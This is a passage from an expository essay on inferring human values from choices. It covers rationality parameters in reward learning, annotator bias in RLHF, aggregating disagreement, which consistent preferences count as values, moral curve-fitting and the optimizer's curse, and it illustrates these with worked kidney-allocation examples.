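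When the robot knew exactly how a person was irrational, it often learned more from them than from a perfectly rational person. This happened at one or more levels of every type of irrationality except loss aversion. The paper's driving simulation shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed, so the robot could not tell how much they valued it. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead also merged unless they valued speed highly, in which case they went off the road to overtake.

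| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the robot gives to the driver's true values |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the paper's scores. There were four possible sets of values, so 25% means the robot learned almost nothing.

An approximately correct model of the defect was often sufficient. A robot that was given the type of defect but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed noise, as did a robot that modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness. But each simulated person had only one cleanly defined defect, while real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues also note that an earlier attempt by Rohin Shah and others to learn people's biases from data brought very little benefit.

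### Assuming too little noise

Even if noise is the right model, the analyst has to decide how much to expect. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating the rationality parameter β is much worse than underestimating it.

Suppose patient A is really better than B by 1, and a person with β = 1 chooses between them 100 times, picking A 73 times. An analyst starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that A is better by 1 and that the patients are equal. The odds after the 100 choices depend on the β the analyst assumes.

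| Assumed β | Odds for the true hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 to 1 in favour |
| 1 (correct) | 59,000 to 1 in favour |
| 5 | about 7 × 10²⁸ to 1 against |

If the analyst assumes β = 5, the person should almost never pick the worse patient. The analyst therefore treats each of the 27 choices of B as overwhelming evidence that B isn't worse, and becomes nearly certain of the wrong conclusion. If the analyst assumes β = 0.2, they learn slowly but reach the right conclusion.

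Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that if someone makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that if the person never makes mistakes, their true values fit best whatever β the analyst assumes. That argument needs an extra condition, because another set of values that separates the chosen option more sharply from the rest would fit better. Still, overestimating β can make the analyst confident in the wrong values, while underestimating it makes them unsure.

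The harm depends on the analyst's hypotheses having a fixed scale. An analyst who assumed β = 5 but could also consider a gap of 0.2 would find that it fits perfectly, because only the product of β and the gap matters. Ghosal and colleagues' robot had to choose from a fixed list of 1,000 possible reward functions. A reward model for a chatbot can usually rescale its scores freely, so a constant error in β does it little harm. Errors that differ between questions or people can do more.

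In their simulations, people moved around coloured grids and gave a robot feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or telling the robot when to stop. To estimate β, the researchers first gave each simulated person four known goals and asked for feedback five times on each. They then collected five more pieces of feedback about an unknown goal. With the estimated β, the robot did almost as well as with the true value. When the person was very noisy, it did much better than with the default of 1.

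Fitting β also improved the results for some biases that aren't noise. It helped with people who were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moments, but not with optimists, and it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias. In one extreme case of short-sightedness, the noisy model reproduced the person's behaviour well but couldn't recover their values, because nearly every candidate set of values fitted equally well. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which implies that a good fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee that the learned values are right.

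These results suggest that some of the damage Chan and colleagues found in the earlier experiment may have come from assuming too little noise. They fixed β at 10 in their main comparison instead of fitting it, and a fitted β might have reduced the damage.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people pursuing assigned goals. When people demonstrated a route using deliberately slippery controls, the fitted β worked better than the default. Fitting β made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

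### Letting β vary from answer to answer

A single β for each kind of feedback still treats every answer of that kind as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each comparison. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a known bias. Then

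β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. A comparison with a low β has little influence on the reward model.

One of their examples is a classic puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method would give that answer a low β and the correct answer a high one.

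They tested it on about 29,000 questions that each had an unbiased answer and a biased one. They labelled the biased answer as the preferred one for a set proportion of the questions, trained a reward model on these labels, and used that model to train a chatbot. The table shows how often the chatbot then gave the unbiased answer to new questions. Without this training, the chatbot gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time.

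| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

In the fixed-β column, balanced errors cancelled out and left the chatbot undecided, but when the errors leaned one way, the chatbot learned the bias almost completely. Other fixed values of β did no better, as one would expect if a constant only rescales the scores. With three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer gets the higher score only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of the biased labels.

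The method depends on how well the judge recognises the bias. It improved the results by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognised over 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four on which the judge was near chance. Although Horter and colleagues describe the system as learning without privileged information about the bias, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its judgements were systematically reversed, and chose k and θ by how well they separated correct from biased answers.

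The researchers generated the biased labels themselves, so no people took part. The questions also had accepted answers, as the Linda puzzle does, so the other answer could be called biased. To decide whether someone was biased in choosing kidney patient A, a judge would need a view of what that person ought to value. The judge would then be supplying an assumption about the planner that can't be inferred from behaviour.

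### People who are still finding out what they like

Most methods assume that the person's values and planner stay the same while the researcher watches. But a new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a model that treats all their choices as equally good evidence will wrongly infer that they like the genres they were only trying out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from such a person's choices, depending on how the person learns.

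Suppose first that the person's average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the person's best option by assuming that their latest choice is their favourite, and will do nearly as well as the person does. But the observer is not guaranteed to learn anything more about the person's preferences. For example, someone who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or may like all genres equally, and they would behave the same way in both cases.

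Now suppose the person keeps choosing by the logistic rule while their estimates of what they like approach the truth. The observer can count how often they choose each genre and take logarithms. If someone with β = 1 settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than documentaries. Early exploration distorts these figures less as choices accumulate. The guarantee weakens for options the person rarely picks.

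The logistic learner reveals more because they keep making slightly worse choices, and how often they make each one shows how much worse it is. But the observer has to know β and that the choices follow the logistic rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer no experiments, and they acknowledge that the rule doesn't capture people's limited ability to reason.

### Answers to a question the model didn't ask

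An annotator can also be consistent and unbiased but judge something other than what the analyst assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues designed a delivery game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compare two short stretches of driving. One van might take a detour to collect a coin while the other heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet. The first van has more points so far, but the second has made better decisions.

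The standard model assumes that people compare the points. Many people compare the decisions instead, and a model that treats their answers as noisy sums of points will learn the wrong values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model.

| What they changed | People in each group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points, or the quality of the decisions, next to each stretch | 39–43 | People moved clearly towards whichever measure they saw |
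| Trained people to use one measure | 10 | People moved clearly towards the measure they learned |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | A clear shift towards points, but none towards decisions |
| Reworded the question | 9 | A small shift towards points, and no clear shift towards decisions |

The reworded questions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game that involved chance, another wording moved people towards a measure the researchers hadn't intended. Better conformity didn't always improve the learned values, since training people to compare points in the original game made those values worse.

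The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, dozens of which could come from the same person. Everyone also pursued a score the researchers had taught them. With people's own values, this approach could remove the detail the analyst is looking for. Someone who learned to add up the eight rows of the kidney table would give answers that fit a weighted sum closely, even if they had originally thought dependents matter more when the patient is young.

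Annotators' answers can also depend on what they believe about the AI system. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one away from it. An annotator who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes will prefer the long road, even though both weigh speed against safety in the same way.

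An annotator's belief about what the system can do is an omitted feature, and a wrong belief can produce a harmful preference. Suppose a risky move gains 10 if the system then acts well and loses 10 if it doesn't, while a safe move gains nothing. The risky move is better only if the system acts well more than half the time. An annotator who wrongly believes that it does will recommend the risky move, and the system will learn to take it. In an experiment with people, Dandekar and colleagues found that they could change annotators' preferences by changing the annotators' beliefs about what the system could do.

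### Questions chosen by a wrong model

To save time, researchers often use the model to choose each question, picking the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the weights given the answers so far. This *active learning* is efficient if the model is right, but Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) show in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that when the model is wrong, the chosen questions can leave the researcher worse off than random ones. They call this *active learning bias*.

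Suppose the value of a transplant rises with the square of a feature *x* that runs from 0 to 10, but the researcher assumes a straight line. The most informative places to measure a straight line are its two ends, so the computer asks only about *x* = 0 and *x* = 10. The line through those answers is 10*x*, which gives 50 at the midpoint, where the true value is 25. Questions spread evenly over the range would produce the line 10*x* − 16.7, which gives 33 at the midpoint. The average squared error over the whole range is about 333 for the first line and 56 for the second. More answers at the two ends won't help, because the first line's error appears only between them.

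Sloman and colleagues found the same effect in simulated choices between a gamble and no change. When both the simulated people and the researcher's model followed expected utility theory, chosen questions led to the right answer faster than random ones. But when the people followed cumulative prospect theory and the model assumed expected utility, 100 chosen questions led to worse predictions than 100 random ones. The bias was generally larger when the model was further from the truth.

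Assuming more noise than there was reduced the bias. In the experiments with curves, the reduction came almost entirely from making the model less confident, rather than from changing which questions it chose. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which penalises confident errors heavily and vague ones lightly. Even so, the advice agrees with that of Ghosal and colleagues, who found that a good estimate of β matters more in active learning, because β also affects which kind of feedback the robot asks for. In their simulations, the robot learned most about highly rational people from demonstrations, and more about noisy people from comparisons.

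A kidney survey in which a computer chooses the questions would need some random pairs for the same reason. If the computer models preferences as a weighted sum of features and selects only pairs where that sum is uncertain, respondents may seldom see the combinations of features that would reveal an interaction.

### Disagreement recorded as noise

The last error is to treat answers pooled from many people as if they came from one noisy person, as reward models normally do. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the differences between answers come from *hidden context*, such as who is answering, such a model ranks the options by their *Borda count*. This is a score from voting theory that amounts to an option's average win rate against the other options.

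Suppose a hospital pools people's views on three rules for allocating kidneys: the longest wait first, the most life years first, or a lottery. Say 60% of people rank them in that order, and the other 40% put life years first, the lottery second and the longest wait last. Nobody ever contradicts themselves. The table shows how often each rule wins.

| Rule | Against longest wait | Against life years | Against lottery | Average |
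|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Most life years | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Lottery | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the longest wait to either alternative, but life years has the highest average. If all three comparisons come up equally often, the fitted logistic model gives life years the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people would choose life years over the longest wait, although only 40% do. If the hospital had never asked about the lottery, the longest wait would have come first. The learned ranking of two options can therefore depend on a third option that hardly anyone wants.

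The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the college chatbot example, it uses only the 80–20 split between users. Suppose seeing information about the Pell Grant lowers value by 1 unit for each high-income user and raises it by 10 for each low-income user. Showing it is then better by 1.2 units on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), yet the model ranks other content higher.

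Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread is a sign that hidden context may matter, but it doesn't identify the context, and fresh noise could also widen the spread.

Recording who gave each answer allows a more direct check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a language model can predict a person's ratings from different kinds of information about them. A sample of the person's earlier ratings was the most useful, followed by a *value profile* (a short description of the person's values that another language model wrote from those ratings) and then demographic information. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the earlier ratings, and grouping people by similar profiles explained disagreement between raters better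 than the best demographic grouping.

An analyst who records only age, sex and politics will therefore mistake more of the stable differences between raters for noise than one who tracks which answers came from the same person. The variation that remains unpredictable may be noise or may come from something that neither the ratings nor the profile captured.

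## Which consistent sensitivities should count as values

Asking someone the same questions repeatedly can show that they respond reliably to a feature, but not that they value it. Someone choosing which of two patients should get a kidney may consistently favour the one on the left of the screen, and be annoyed to learn this. The same person may believe that a long wait should count, but remember to consider it in only half the comparisons. If an analyst kept only the reliable sensitivities, the value function would include screen position and omit a sincere concern for waiting time.

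So the analyst needs to know both whether a sensitivity recurs and whether the person *endorses* it, meaning they would stand by it after noticing it and thinking it over.

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Always favours patients with young children, and stands by it | Always leans towards the patient on the left, and calls it a mistake |
| **Inconsistent** | Believes long waits should count, but forgets them in half the pairs | Marks drinkers down only when irritable, and regrets it |

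The concern for young children belongs in the value function, and the irritable reactions can go into the noise term if nobody has recorded the chooser's mood. The tendency to pick the patient on the left belongs in neither. Suppose patient A is better than patient B by 1, and being on the left makes a patient seem better by 0.3. Under the logistic rule, the chooser picks A 79% of the time when A is on the left and 67% when A is on the right. An analyst can estimate this effect along with the others, then set it to zero when using the model to rank patients.

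The forgotten waits are harder to handle. If a year of waiting is worth 0.4 when the chooser thinks of it and 0 when they forget it, a fitted model will give it a weight of roughly 0.2. The chooser might give it 0.4 on reflection. Using 0.4 would correct a lapse of attention, but if Aronowitz is right that people are partly indifferent to what they keep overlooking, 0.2 may describe the chooser better.

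### Preferences about preferences

People have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous or less biased. AI researchers call these *meta-preferences*. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate values from mistakes, and meta-preferences provide some of the missing evidence.

Fear of touching a flame and fear of flying can be equally strong and reliable. Hardly anyone wants to lose the first, while many nervous passengers would gladly lose the second. Fear on a roller coaster is somewhere in between. Riders know the track is safe and don't want to be paralysed with terror, but they don't want the ride to feel bland either.

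Some AI researchers propose building a value function from a person's simple preferences, weighted by strength, and then letting meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. Suppose our chooser's answers imply a value of 0.6 for normal body weight, but the chooser strongly wishes not to judge patients by their bodies. The procedure might cut the 0.6 to zero, or only to 0.5 if the wish were vague. Meta-preferences don't automatically override simple preferences, so someone with a mild desire to follow a formal code of conduct doesn't have to give up a deep love for a particular person.

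Endorsement can depend on wording as much as any other answer. A religious believer may say no to "Do you want to doubt your god?" and yes to "Do you want to learn the truth?", though both questions could lead to the same inquiry. Asking can also create a new opinion. The proposed remedy is short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible, but these leave little room for the reflection that was the reason for asking.

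Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. A wish for simple values would reinforce itself because it is simple, but a wish for complex values is also simple, so it would undermine itself. Researchers can prevent such loops by arranging preferences in levels and letting each preference act only on the levels below it, though someone still has to decide who or what goes at the top level.

### Wordings that mean the same

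Another test is whether a sensitivity persists when the wording changes but the content doesn't. A chooser who accepts "a 2% chance of rejection" but balks at "a 98% chance of acceptance" is responding to the wording. This test is easy to run and doesn't rely on introspection.

Averaging over equivalent descriptions requires deciding which descriptions are equivalent, and that decision can already contain a moral view. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter may regard "causing a death" and "failing to prevent a death" as two descriptions of the same result, but many people think these are different acts. Averaging over the two would erase a distinction that those people care about.

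Prejudice can also pass the test easily. A chooser who favours patients from their own ethnic group may do so however the researcher phrases the question. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a sensitivity should count as a value, although failing it is good evidence against this when the person agrees that the wordings are equivalent.

### Tired or clearer

Preferences also change over time, and Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. A legitimate change might come from reflection or experience with more cases, and an arbitrary one from fatigue, wandering attention or the time of day.

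Their hardest case is the 196 of 404 participants who relied on fewer features as the sessions went by. If these people were getting tired, their early answers are the better guide, because they were still considering all the information presented. If they were working out what mattered to them, their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which people began with complicated rules and simplified them as they made more choices.

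Ordinary tiredness should build up over sixty pairs and lift before the next session, whereas a clearer view should last. The simplification continued across sessions, which counts somewhat against tiredness, though boredom with the whole study could last too. A more direct test would use pairs of patients who differ only in the feature the person has dropped. Someone who stopped reading the waiting-time row to save effort will probably still choose the patient with the longer wait, but someone who has decided that waiting doesn't matter will have no reason to.

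Prediction errors can help show whether a change has happened. For the participants who were least stable on both of the study's measures, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tracked its errors over the later ones. In three of four tests, the errors grew with distance from the training answers. A fixed rule with constant noise would produce many errors, but they would not increase in this way. Something about these people's answers was therefore changing, though either growing carelessness or a new moral outlook could explain the increase.

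What a developer should do depends on the cause. Giving extra weight to recent choices makes sense if someone is still learning what they think, but it is harmful if they are getting tired. Some people kept using many features and kept contradicting themselves. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people's views may still be forming, in which case the developer should show them more cases and wait. Or they may simply favour complex deliberation, in which case the developer could use their present views and point out the contradictions to them. The researchers want future studies to collect people's reasons as well, to help tell which explanation is right.

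### Reasons, real and invented

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build preferences from reasons and values, and that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. On this view, an analyst should find out which concepts people apply, such as fairness or cruelty, and treat those concepts as the inputs to people's decisions.

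An analyst can also use the reason for a sensitivity to work out how it should extend to new cases. If someone favours parents because young children would lose a carer, the preference should fade when the children are grown. Nobody could give a comparable reason for preferring the left side of the screen.

However, people can invent reasons for choices they made on other grounds. If the chooser who favours the left-hand patient is asked why they picked patient A, they will point to a row that favours A rather than mention her position. The pair in the first section has four rows that favour A and four that favour B, so the chooser will have a respectable reason for picking either patient.

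An analyst can check a stated reason by using it to predict new choices. If the chooser says they picked patient A because A had waited longer, the analyst can show new pairs with the longer-waiting patient on the right. The stated reason gains support if the chooser still picks that patient, and loses support if they stick to the same side of the screen. Keswani and colleagues asked the people who finished all five sessions to score and rank the features and describe their strategy, and these answers could be used for a similar check.

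When people's stated reasons disagree with their choices, the reasons may still be useful. Someone who says that work hours shouldn't count, yet responds to them, may be describing the rule they endorse and want to follow rather than how they actually chose. A preference also isn't disqualified by the lack of a reason, since plenty of people can't explain why they love a piece of music.

### Fit with the rest of a person's values

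de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from a puzzle about prediction. He has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. People value many outcomes for what they lead to, so knowing some of a person's values lets an observer work out others.

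He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(o) = r(o) + sum of the impacts of o on other outcomes

where r(o) is the value the person places on *o* for its own sake. The impact of *o* on another outcome is how much *o* changes that outcome's expected value, according to the person's own beliefs. One of his characters, Miriam, gets a flu vaccine. With invented numbers, suppose that flu is worth −10 to her, that staying healthy is worth 0, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Its impact is (0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10), or 1.5. If she believed she was immune already, the impact would be zero. A system that learned only from her behaviour might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated.

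De Font-Reaulx wants to predict values that people have never had the chance to show, but the formula also suggests checking whether a sensitivity they have shown promotes something else they care about. Favouring patients who could work longer hours passes this check if the chooser believes that hours reflect quality of life, while favouring the patient on the left fails it.

However, this check doesn't support values that someone holds for their own sake. A widow who refuses a perfect copy of her wedding ring may not want the original for any further purpose. Every chain of instrumental values has to end in something valued for its own sake, so a poor fit is a reason to ask the person about the sensitivity rather than delete it.

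The formula also leaves open how many things people value for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex. But the scorpion is an easy case, because almost any list of human values would lead to the same answer. It is much less clear that a few basic values would predict how someone weighs a long wait against two past crimes.

A consistent preference can also depend on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking because they wrongly think it barely affects their health, and he leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke. Similarly, a chooser might give underweight patients lower priority for a kidney because they falsely believe that these patients' bodies usually reject transplants. This chooser is consistent under every wording, endorses the preference, gives a reason that predicts new choices, and holds other values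 that support it, but would still drop the preference on learning that the belief is false.

### Moral intuitions as data points

Moral philosophers have a similar problem when a theory conflicts with an intuition about a case. They can revise the theory or treat the intuition as a mistake. Beckstead (2013) treats this as literally a problem of fitting a curve through scattered measurements, where the measurements are intuitions and the curve is a theory of how considerations such as well-being and equality determine what is best. A sufficiently wiggly curve will pass through every point, but such *overfitting* usually makes it predict new points worse than a smoother curve that misses a few.

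His method is Bayesian. A theory's probability after seeing the data is proportional to its *prior* (how plausible it was beforehand) multiplied by how probable the theory makes the data. The more error he expects in the intuitions, the more the prior matters.

Hanson goes further in *Why health is not special*, concluding that people who expect more error in their intuitions should prefer simpler principles that depend less on context. He adds that this might, but need not, lead them to something as simple as utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being.

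In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers illustrates the danger with Immanuel Kant. One of Kant's central principles is to treat humanity in any person as an end, never merely as a means. The principle doesn't mention gender, yet Kant accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers describes his position as a theory with an extra parameter, added to match what people around him took for granted. She doesn't claim that Kant reasoned that way. But a theory that made exceptions hard to add might have shown that the prevailing opinion was bad data.

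### When the curve-fitting argument works

Whether to add an exception depends on its size, the number of intuitions and the kind of error in them. Suppose a simple theory is right except that one type of case needs a correction of size *e*. Leaving out the correction costs *e*² in squared error each time such a case comes up. Alternatively, a philosopher can estimate the correction from *n* intuitions about cases of that type. Let each intuition have its own independent error, with standard deviation *s*, and let all of them share a further error with standard deviation *t*. On average, adding the exception improves the theory only if

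e² > t² + s²/n

With *e* = 0.5 and *s* = 2, the number of intuitions needed is:

| Shared error (t) | Intuitions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 16 |
| 0.3 | more than 25 |
| 0.4 | more than 44 |
| 0.5 or more | no number is enough |

If the intuitions share no error, the curve-fitting argument works, but only for small samples. The philosopher should leave the exception out after ten intuitions and include it after a hundred. Independent noise is therefore as much a reason to collect more cases as to prefer a simple theory.

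Beckstead uses two compasses to show what shared error does. One points north on average, with independent errors to either side, so anyone who watches it long enough can find north. Someone then takes a single reading from it and sets a second compass to waver around that reading. Watching the second compass reveals only the direction that person chose. If the first compass's errors have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the average of 100 readings from it is typically off by 3 degrees, while the average of 100 readings from the second is typically off by about 30.

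The same distinction affects how strongly counterexamples count against a theory. Suppose intuitions are right 60% of the time, and ten of them contradict a theory but agree with its rival. If their errors are independent, the ten shift the odds against the theory by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If a single cause makes them all right or all wrong, the factor is only 1.5. Beckstead has in mind objections such as the intuition that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. A critic can invent many variations on that comparison, but if the same bias causes the reaction to each one, the variations add almost no evidence.

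We have good reason to expect shared errors. Beckstead points to the moral horrors that whole societies once accepted, to known biases in judgement, and to firm convictions that contradict one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that some deeply held moral beliefs come from mental shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. *Minimal Morality*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats framing effects and cultural differences as signs of "lots of noise" in moral intuitions. But a frame or a culture pushes many answers in the same direction, so these errors won't average out. For example, collecting more intuitions from Kant's neighbours would have made the exception for husbands look better supported.

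When errors are shared, Beckstead relies on his priors, but this favours a simple theory only if the priors do. He explicitly allows that the truth about morality may be complex and messy. Someone who starts out expecting hundreds of exceptions will still expect them if the data are poor. And if there are hundreds of exceptions, each too small to estimate, a simple theory may predict better than a badly fitted complicated one and still be wrong about every exception.

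The argument also needs an independent standard of error. Powers assumes that there are moral facts that intuitions can get wrong. An analyst modelling one person's values can't appeal to such facts, so an odd reaction isn't a mistake merely because it doesn't fit a simple formula. It may be a mistake if the person would reject it on reflection or if it rests on a false belief.

### Kamm's fine distinctions

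The philosopher Frances Kamm treats small differences between cases as evidence of intricate moral principles. Many people accept diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but reject pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Both choices save five people and kill one, so on Kamm's method some other feature of the cases must explain why people judge them differently.

In Kamm's Tractor Case, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and diverting the trolley makes it hit one person, whose body stops the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the diverted trolley still hits the person, but it stops the tractor by pressing a switch as it turns. One person dies and five live in both versions, but only in the first does hitting that person help to save the five. If someone accepts diverting the trolley in one version and rejects it in the other, this counts under Kamm's method as evidence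 that such causal roles matter.

Powers thinks this practice risks overfitting, because philosophers keep adding parameters to match reactions to ever stranger cases. She counts 25 trolley cases in the index of one of Kamm's books. The usual safeguards from science don't transfer well. Ethicists may have too few good cases to set some aside for testing, and they can't check a theory's verdict by observation, as a forecaster can check a forecast against the weather. She also doesn't think simplicity can do more than break ties between theories that are otherwise equally good.

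She suggests examining the cases more closely. A simple rule, "harm one to save many", generates both the standard trolley case and the footbridge. The tractor cases need an extra clause, so philosophers should be slower to revise a model because of them. Powers concedes that some strange cases may be important for other reasons, and that a moral law without exceptions would have to cover the tractor cases too.

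A strange case can still be well controlled. If the same bias affects both tractor cases equally, it cancels out when Kamm compares them, but it would remain if she averaged them. The comparison fails when an error affects only one case. Pushing a man involves touching him and pulling a switch doesn't, so the footbridge reaction could come from an aversion to physical contact that people would disown. Testing this requires another case, perhaps one with a trapdoor instead of a push. Some of the proliferation of cases that worries Powers is an attempt to rule out this kind of error.

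### Features that count both ways

*Moral particularists*, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that a feature must count in the same direction in every case. Nine years on the kidney waiting list normally counts in a patient's favour. But if the patient spent those years turning down suitable kidneys, the wait may count for nothing, or even against them.

An analyst can handle that example by adding an interaction between waiting time and refused offers. A particularist would reply that further circumstances could reverse the new rule too, and that there may be no finite list of interactions that covers them all. If that is right, an analyst who fits a curve that smooths over the exceptions would be removing correct judgements.

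If particularism is true in its strongest form, however, judgements about past patients are little guide to the next one, and a value model becomes a lookup table that can't be extended to new cases. A milder version holds that features usually count one way, with reversals too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. This is easier to reconcile with the evidence, because the success of weighted sums doesn't refute it. Finding exceptions that people repeat and endorse, but that no further rule predicts, would support it. Most of the exceptions that researchers found in the Moral Machine data, such as leniency towards children who crossed illegally, could be predicted by further rules, since adding a handful of them made the simple model perform as well as the neural network.

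## What optimisation does to features treated as noise

A value model can leave out something people care about and still lead to good decisions, provided that acting on the model doesn't change how the missing feature turns out. Let *x* be the recorded features of an outcome and *z* a feature that the model omits. P(z | x) gives how common each level of *z* is in the data among outcomes with recorded features *x*. The best an analyst can do without *z* is to average the true value V over those levels:

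model's value of x = Σ P(z | x) × V(x, z)

Once somebody acts on the model, *z* has some distribution Q(z | x) among the outcomes that result, so

actual value of x = Σ Q(z | x) × V(x, z)

If Q equals P, the two lines are equal, and the analyst can treat *z* as random however much people care about it. Otherwise, the model's error is Σ (Q − P) × V.

Suppose half the patients on a kidney list have a child under five, whatever their other characteristics, and having one raises a patient's value by 2. A model without the children's ages adds 1 for everyone. A hospital that uses this model to rank the patients already on the list will misjudge individuals, but half the patients it picks will have a young child, so the model will be right on average.

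Now suppose the software also decides which clinics to invite referrals from. It finds a university clinic where patients would gain many life years and only 5% have a young child. The feature is now worth 0.1 per patient on average, but the model still adds 1.

### Picking the best of 1,000 noisy scores

Real noise is a milder problem. Suppose the true values of 1,000 options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each option's score is its true value plus an independent error with variance 0.25. The scores then have variance 1.25 and standard deviation 1.12. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.12, or about 3.6. True value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores, so the top-scoring option's true value averages 80% of its score, or about 2.9.

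The winner is worth 0.7 less than its score because the option with the top score usually has an error in its favour, even though the errors average zero across all the options. Selection still helps a great deal, since an option picked at random would be worth 0 on average and perfect scores would have raised the result only to 3.24.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their other simulation figures in 2007, but disappointment still shrank as the options' true values moved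 further apart.

The standard correction, which Muehlhauser (2011) recommends in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it on the estimates, and choose the option with the highest expected value. If every estimate is equally noisy, this lowers the expected value of the chosen option without changing the choice. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change the choice too. With the bell curve above as the prior, an option that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.4, while one that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2.

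### Trading away an omitted feature

Suppose a hospital ward divides 100 hours of staff time between treatment (*a*) and talking with patients (*b*), and the true value of the division is √a + √b. The ward has always spent about 50 hours talking with patients, so an analyst modelling this value had little reason to notice that those hours mattered and left them out. The analyst's model scores the division as √a.

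| Treatment hours | Conversation hours | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Moving from an even split to 100 hours of treatment raises the score by 41% and lowers the true value by 29%. The last hour adds 0.5% to the score and removes about 9% of the true value, a worse ratio than for any earlier hour. More data from the same ward wouldn't reveal the problem, because conversation there always stayed close to 50 hours. On a ward that started with 10 hours of treatment, using the same model would raise the true value at first and lower it later.

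The random errors in the first example were unrelated to the true values. Here the score rises because the optimiser takes hours away from something valuable, so searching harder makes the outcome worse.

### Errors with a long tail

Independent errors can also ruin a selection if very large ones are common enough. Suppose the scores are exact except for a glitch that adds 10 to one option in 1,000, regardless of its true value. The table compares this glitch with the earlier bell-curve errors.

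| Number of options | True value of the winner, bell-curve errors | True value of the winner, rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

With 100 options there is usually no glitch, and the best option wins. With 1,000 there is a 63% chance of at least one glitch, and if there is one, the winner is usually an ordinary option with a glitch. With 10,000 there are about ten options with glitches, and the best of them wins. The results improve again because every glitch here is the same size. If there were always bigger and rarer glitches, a longer search would keep finding them.

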